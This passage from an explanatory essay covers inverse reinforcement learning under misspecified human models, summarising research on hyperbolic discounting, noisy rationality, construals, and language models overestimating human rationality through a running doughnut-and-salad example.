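After ten days with seven doughnuts and three salads, the odds are about 55 to 1. After 100 days with 73 doughnuts, they are about $10^{20}$ to 1. If Ana in fact discounts hyperbolically and values the salad 4 units more, the AI is now almost certain of something false, because Bayes' rule only compares the hypotheses on the AI's list and that list doesn't include the true one.

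Steinhardt and Evans ran a similar calculation for a procrastinator called Alice. She has nine days to do a tedious task, such as writing a paper, and leaves it until the last day. The AI must infer how much she values finishing. A fully rational person would do the task on the first day or never, because waiting only makes the reward slightly smaller. After six days, a model that allowed for noise but no other limits gave a very high probability that Alice didn't care about the task. After she did it, the model's estimate of its value to her was only a little higher than at the start. A second model, which also allowed for hyperbolic discounting of unknown strength, never gave a high probability that she didn't care.

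Checking predictions may not reveal the error either. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who does a boring task for 99 days to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model that says she enjoys boring tasks will be right 99% of the time. Suppose it gives boring work a probability of 0.99 each day, while a second model understands her goal but gives each day's actual behaviour a probability of only 0.9, because it wrongly expects her to take days off. The record then favours the wrong model by

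$$\frac{0.99^{99} \times 0.01}{0.9^{100}} \approx 140.$$

If someone offered her a shortcut to the goal, the favoured model would predict that she would refuse it and continue the boring work.

Steinhardt and Evans find it reasonable to think that the details of how a person works would reveal what she is working towards, but they point to language modelling as a warning. Linguistic theory holds that sentences have a tree structure, yet models that treated text as a simple sequence of words predicted it better than models built on trees.

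The type of data matters too. Companies often have short records of many people instead of long records of one person. If 73% of a bakery's customers buy doughnuts on a given day, the same 73% may buy them every day, or every customer may buy them on 73% of days. A learner that cannot distinguish these two cases will have trouble recognising a lapse in one person's behaviour.

### Which mistakes a learner can tolerate

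Some errors in the model of choice do no harm. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which ones. In their framework, a person with the true reward function $R^*$ behaves according to some rule $g$, but the learner assumes a different rule $f$. With unlimited data, it settles on a reward function $R_H$ that would produce the observed behaviour if its assumption were true:

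$$f(R_H) = g(R^*).$$

The learner tolerates the mistake if $R_H$ is always equivalent to $R^*$. Skalse and Abate use two standards of equivalence. The weaker one requires the two reward functions to have the same best policies. The stricter one requires them to rank all policies in the same order, which matters when an AI can't carry out the best policy and has to choose among the others.

They applied both standards to three common models of choice. In the third, maximum causal entropy, which is related to noisy rationality, a person tries to earn rewards while also keeping her actions as random as possible.

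| Assumed model | Mistakes that leave the best policies correct | Mistakes that leave the whole ranking correct |
|---|---|---|
| People choose optimally | None | None |
| Noisy rationality | Any, if the best actions are always the most likely ones | Only a wrong level of noise |
| Maximum causal entropy | A wider class with no simple description | Only a wrong weight on randomness |

Noisy rationality is therefore a much safer assumption than perfect rationality. An AI that assumes noisy rationality can be wrong about how often Ana makes mistakes, and about which mistakes are common, and still learn what is best for her. But this is guaranteed only if the best option is her most frequent choice in every situation. At the bakery window she buys the doughnut 73% of the time although she values the salad more, so the guarantee doesn't apply to her.

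All three models require the correct discount rate and a correct account of what the person's actions lead to. Suppose the AI assumes that a reward loses half its weight with each period of delay. It can't distinguish an Ana who gets 10 from the salad from one who gets 5 from the walk to the café and nothing from the salad, because both would value the trip at 5. If a reward really keeps 90% of its weight, the trip is worth 9 to the first Ana and still 5 to the second. The first should then go to the café, and the second should stop at the bakery for a doughnut worth 6.

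This result surprised Skalse and Abate because researchers usually pick the discount rate somewhat arbitrarily. They show that it extends to nearly any natural model of choice. Even with a correct model, the inferred rewards are not guaranteed to work where actions have different consequences, such as in a new city.

These results assume a finite number of situations and actions, unlimited data, and no prior restriction on what a person might want. Any difference in the best policies, however small, also counts as a failure. Skalse and Abate expect that a nearly correct discount rate would give nearly correct policies, but the 2022 paper doesn't prove it. They studied how much small errors matter in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024).

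### How large the error can be

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) examines how far the inferred rewards can be from the true ones when the model of the person is only slightly wrong. It assumes that the learner picks the reward function that makes the observed behaviour most likely, and that a correct model would identify a single reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann's result shows that the second assumption leaves out a large part of the problem.

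When a person chooses from a continuous range, such as any amount of sugar, even a tiny flaw in the assumed model of that person can cause a large error in what the system learns. Hong and colleagues proved that, however small the flaw, some possible person would mislead the learner so badly that its squared error exceeds half of the largest possible.

To see how, suppose that people who dislike sugar nearly always add very little to their coffee, but one time in a thousand they add exactly 9.3172 grams. People who like sugar add about 9 grams, but hardly ever that precise amount. If the AI sees Ana add 9.3172 grams, it should conclude that she dislikes sugar. An AI that doesn't know about this habit will conclude that she likes sugar, even though its model of her is right 99.9% of the time.

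Hong and colleagues think such cases are unlikely in practice, because the person's quirk has to match exactly what the AI happened to observe. They also prove a more favourable result. Let $\theta^*$ stand for the true rewards, $\tilde\theta$ for the inferred ones, and $D$ for the average divergence between the person's real choices and the model's predictions, in the situations she actually meets. Then, on average over the data,

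$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde\theta - \theta^*\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\,D.$$

The constant $c$ comes from a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, as the reward for something grows, an option that has become less attractive must not become more attractive again. For example, someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla should not switch to vanilla because chocolate gets better. The sugar habit breaks this condition, and Hong and colleagues found that some simple navigation problems do too.

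When the condition holds, improving the model lowers the limit on the error. If $c = 0.5$ and $D = 0.01$, the squared error is at most 0.04 on average, and halving $D$ halves the limit. But if $c = 0.001$, the limit is 20, which may be no help. The limits that Hong and colleagues derive for particular biases can also be very loose. If a person has two actions, rewards of at most 1 and a true discount factor of 0.9, and the model assumes 0.99, the limit on the divergence is 360.

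This is compatible with Skalse and Abate's result on discounting. Skalse and Abate require exactly the right policies and allow for different reward functions that produce the same behaviour, while Hong and colleagues assume there is no such ambiguity and measure distance.

Hong and colleagues tested their more hopeful result on simulated people who underestimated the chance of slipping on a grid, didn't plan far enough ahead, or were still learning a task. In each case, a small error in the model of the person led to a small error in the inferred rewards. They then had ten people play Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft on a pad. The players often crashed before they moved far enough sideways, because they didn't allow properly for gravity. The researchers trained a policy to imitate the players, and gave the learner a series of models that ranged from a near-optimal pilot to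 this imitation. The closer the model was to the imitation, the more accurately the learner inferred where the players were trying to land.

The Lunar Lander result is encouraging, but the test was easy. The learner had to infer only one number, the horizontal position of the pad, and the researchers improved the human model by mixing in the correct one. A designer who adds one known bias to a model of Ana, by contrast, can't be sure that the new model is closer to her overall.

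### When irrational behaviour reveals more

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found in *Human irrationality* that an irrational person is often easier to learn from than a perfectly rational one, provided the AI knows how the person is irrational. If Ana is perfectly rational, she picks a salad over a doughnut every time, whether the salad is 1 unit better or 4. If her choices are noisy, she picks the salad 73% of the time in the first case and 98% in the second, so the AI can infer how strongly she prefers it from how often she picks it.

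Chan and colleagues used simulated people, because experimenters can't assign a bias to a real person or check her true reward function. They altered the standard equation for planning ahead one part at a time, which gave them eight kinds of irrationality, including noise, optimism, an exaggerated sense of control and several forms of short-sightedness. Each simulated person acted in 20 randomly generated environments, each with ten states and two actions per state. Three of the states carried rewards, each with four possible values, so there were $4^3 = 64$ possible reward functions. The AI watched 3, 15 or 30 steps and applied Bayes' rule exactly.

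When the AI had the correct model of the human's biases, seven of the eight biases, at some strength, led to better inferences than perfect rationality did. The exception was a bias that distorts the size of gains and losses. With 30 steps of data, a certain degree of optimism led to the best inferences.

In a driving simulation, a driver who plans far enough ahead merges between two cars whatever her preferences are, so the AI learns little about them from watching her. A short-sighted driver merges if she cares little about speed, but goes off the road to overtake if she cares a lot. With four possible reward functions, the AI got about half of the information it needed to identify the right one from watching the most short-sighted driver, and 0.3% from watching the most far-sighted driver.

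The advantage disappears when the model is wrong. Chan and colleagues also had the AI assume noisy rationality regardless of the person's real bias. They scored it by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the true reward function, so lower scores are better. An AI that gave the true function a probability of one in a thousand would score 6.9, and one that ignored the behaviour and treated all 64 reward functions as equally likely would score $\ln 64 \approx 4.2$. The AI that assumed noisy rationality sometimes scored worse than 4.2, so it would have done better to ignore the behaviour.

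A simulated person who looks only four steps ahead may walk to a small reward because a larger one is too far away for her to consider. An AI that assumes her mistakes are random will infer that the larger reward can't be worth much more to her.

Approximate models did much better. In many cases, the AI only needed to assume the right type of bias, and it beat the noise assumption even when it had the strength of the bias wrong. It also beat the noise assumption when it confused two forms of short-sightedness. This suggests that designers should first include the main kinds of human error in their model and estimate the strength of each one later. Chan and colleagues also suggest training people to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task to a robot, but they did not test this.

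### Simplified pictures of a task

People also make mistakes because their mental picture of a situation, which psychologists call a construal, leaves things out. A simple construal saves effort but can hide a good option. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Ho and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a pedestrian who stands in a bike lane without noticing it. An observer who assumes that she has noticed the lane might conclude that she wants a bicycle to hit her.

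They use a known mathematical result to limit how much an AI can lose by ignoring construals. Let $d$ be the largest difference between what an action really leads to and what the person's construal says it leads to, $R_{\max}$ the largest possible reward, and $\gamma$ the discount factor. The loss is at most

$$\frac{\gamma\,R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\; d.$$

With rewards of at most 1, the formula gives $2d$ for $\gamma = 0.5$ and $90d$ for $\gamma = 0.9$. The potential damage therefore grows quickly as distant consequences matter more, though this is the worst case and not a typical one.

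To test whether the problem arises in practice, Rane and colleagues built three mazes containing large blocks. Most squares of a block were solid, but some, called notches, let a walker through. Simulated walkers headed for a pink goal or a yellow one. Some knew about the notches, and others treated each block as entirely solid. In the hardest case, a walker preferred pink but didn't understand notches, so it could find a route to pink in only one of the three mazes. It went to yellow in the other two, and an ordinary learner became confident that it preferred yellow. A learner that inferred the walker's construal of the maze and its rewards together correctly concluded that it preferred pink.

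The researchers then showed the same routes to 100 people and asked whether each walker had realised she could pass through notches, and whether she preferred pink. In the three easier cases, 98 or 99% of participants identified the preferred goal, compared with 70% in the hardest case. Participants' judgements correlated at 0.97 with the joint learner's and at 0.76 with the ordinary learner's.

The 70% is better evidence than the correlations, which compare only four cases. The question about notches may also have prompted people to think of an explanation they would otherwise have missed. The researchers knew which feature a walker might overlook, and they acknowledge that a real situation has countless such features. On her way home, Ana may not notice the café's new entrance, its longer opening hours, or a sign in its window.

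### What language models assume about people

An AI that interprets Ana's behaviour in 2026 may well use a language model, without any explicit model of her limits. It then relies on whatever the language model has learned about how people choose. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, asked five language models to predict people's answers to 9,831 choices between gambles, such as \$5 for certain or a 50% chance of \$10. At least 15 people had answered each one. The researchers compared the predictions with people's actual answers and with the rule of always taking the gamble with the highest expected value.

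The table gives the correlations when the language models reasoned step by step before answering.

| | With people's actual choices | With the highest expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.64 | 0.93 |
| GPT-4o | 0.61 | 0.94 |
| People | | 0.48 |

The strongest models predicted that people would follow the rule almost perfectly, but their predictions matched actual choices little better than Llama 3 70B's. Their predictions were noisier when they answered without reasoning first, and GPT-4 Turbo sometimes seemed to ignore the probabilities. Liu and colleagues suggest that the models may overestimate human rationality partly because writers and editors remove many mistakes from the training text before publishing it. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to predict monkeys' choices, the choices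 it predicted were less rational and closer to those humans had made.

A second test asked the language models to infer people's preferences from 47 observed choices among sets of objects. GPT-4o's inferences had a correlation of 0.97 with those of human judges. But people also tend to assume that others choose rationally, so GPT-4o and the judges could be wrong in the same way. If a language model read Ana's purchase record and concluded that she prefers doughnuts, a human reviewer who saw only that record might well agree. Designers therefore can't rely on human approval to detect this error.

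Some newer language models also overestimate how well people reason. *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Economists*, from HSE University, describes a study based on a game in which everyone picks a number from 0 to 100. In the usual version, the player closest to some fraction of the average wins. If the fraction is two-thirds and the guesses average 33, the guess closest to 22 wins. A player who expects everyone to reason perfectly will choose 0 and lose. The models made this kind of mistake, playing too cleverly whether their opponents were first-year students or experienced scientists. According to The Daily Star's *AI overestimates human rationality, study finds*, they included Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick, all from 2025. The study doesn't show how models released in 2026 would do.

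Work from 2026 has looked more at the choices language models make for themselves. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) tested models with experiments from psychology and economics designed to reveal human biases. More advanced models gave more human-like answers to questions about preferences, but often gave rational answers to questions about beliefs. In *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026), extended reasoning helped eight models much more with drawing conclusions from evidence than with choosing what evidence to collect. People collected evidence almost optimally but lost accuracy when drawing conclusions from it. Centaur, the model trained on millions of human choices, performed near chance and did not behave like people. So a designer can't get a model of Ana's limits by asking a language model what it would do in her place.

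A similar assumption enters the training of language models. Developers usually build reward models by treating annotators as noisily rational between two replies. Suppose a short reply is 1 unit better than a long one, but 60% of the judgements are hurried and favour the longer reply nine times out of ten. The other 40% are careful and favour the short reply 73% of the time. The short reply then wins

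$$0.6 \times 0.1 + 0.4 \times 0.73 \approx 35\%$$

of the comparisons, and the reward model will score the long reply about 0.6 units higher. More annotators with the same habits would only make this result more precise. Ghafouri and colleagues' finding that annotators' inconsistencies lean in particular directions suggests that the problem is real. Developers could apply the approach of Jacob and colleagues, who estimated how far ahead chess players think, and infer from response times how carefully each annotator read the replies.

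### Living with an imperfect model

The most direct remedy is to have the AI consider several models of choice at once, as Steinhardt and Evans's second model of Alice did. Suppose the AI thinks it equally likely that Ana's only limit is noise and that she also discounts hyperbolically. Her purchases at the window leave these odds unchanged. If noise is the right model, the doughnut is 1 unit better for her, and if discounting is, the salad is 4 units better. Sending salad is then the better choice, by

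$$0.5 \times 4 - 0.5 \times 1 = 1.5 \text{ units}.$$

The AI should send a doughnut only if it is more than 80% sure that the noise model is correct. This threshold assumes that a unit means the same in both models, which the AI can't verify from her purchases.

A longer list of models helps only if one of them is close to the truth. Otherwise, the AI will become confident in whichever wrong model fits best. Designers can slow this down by giving each observation less weight. If each purchase counted a tenth as much, 100 days at the bakery would give odds of about 100 to 1 instead of $10^{20}$ to 1. But the AI would also take longer to learn things that are true.

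A system can ask Ana questions to distinguish between explanations that all fit her purchases. The best questions may be about her beliefs and construal rather than her preferences. "Did you know the café was open?" tests for a false belief, and "Have you seen the new entrance?" tests for something missing from her construal. Both are easier to answer than a question about what she values on reflection.

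But her answers will sometimes be wrong, and a question is useful only if the answer could change what the AI does. Suppose the AI starts at even odds and asks Ana whether she buys doughnuts out of weakness, and her answer is right 80% of the time. If she says yes, the AI sends salad, as it would have done anyway. If she says no, it becomes 80% sure of the noise model, but at 80% the two meals are equally good choices, so asking has not led to a better choice. The question would be worth asking if her answer were more reliable, perhaps because she had thought about it for a day. Steinhardt and Evans consider it an open problem to build a safe and practical algorithm that relies on such considered choices.

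When the AI still can't tell which model is right, it can choose an action that does reasonably well under all of them. It could offer Ana the chance to order a salad each morning, without trying to keep her away from the bakery. If she really prefers doughnuts, she will ignore the offer and lose a few seconds. If she gives in to temptation at the window, the offer lets her decide before she gets there. Sending salad every day without asking would work better than the offer if she gives in to temptation, but worse if she really prefers doughnuts.

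An AI can't wait to act until a plan is right under every possible model of Ana, because Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem guarantees that some model will fit her behaviour and imply that the opposite plan is right. The designers must decide which models are plausible enough to count. For a decision about lunch they can include many, since too much caution only leads to an unnecessary question. Caution is riskier when delay does harm. Suppose Ana's grandfather refuses his medicine. Under one model he has thought it over and doesn't want it, and under another he has forgotten what it is for. If the AI waits until both models support the same action, he goes without the medicine.
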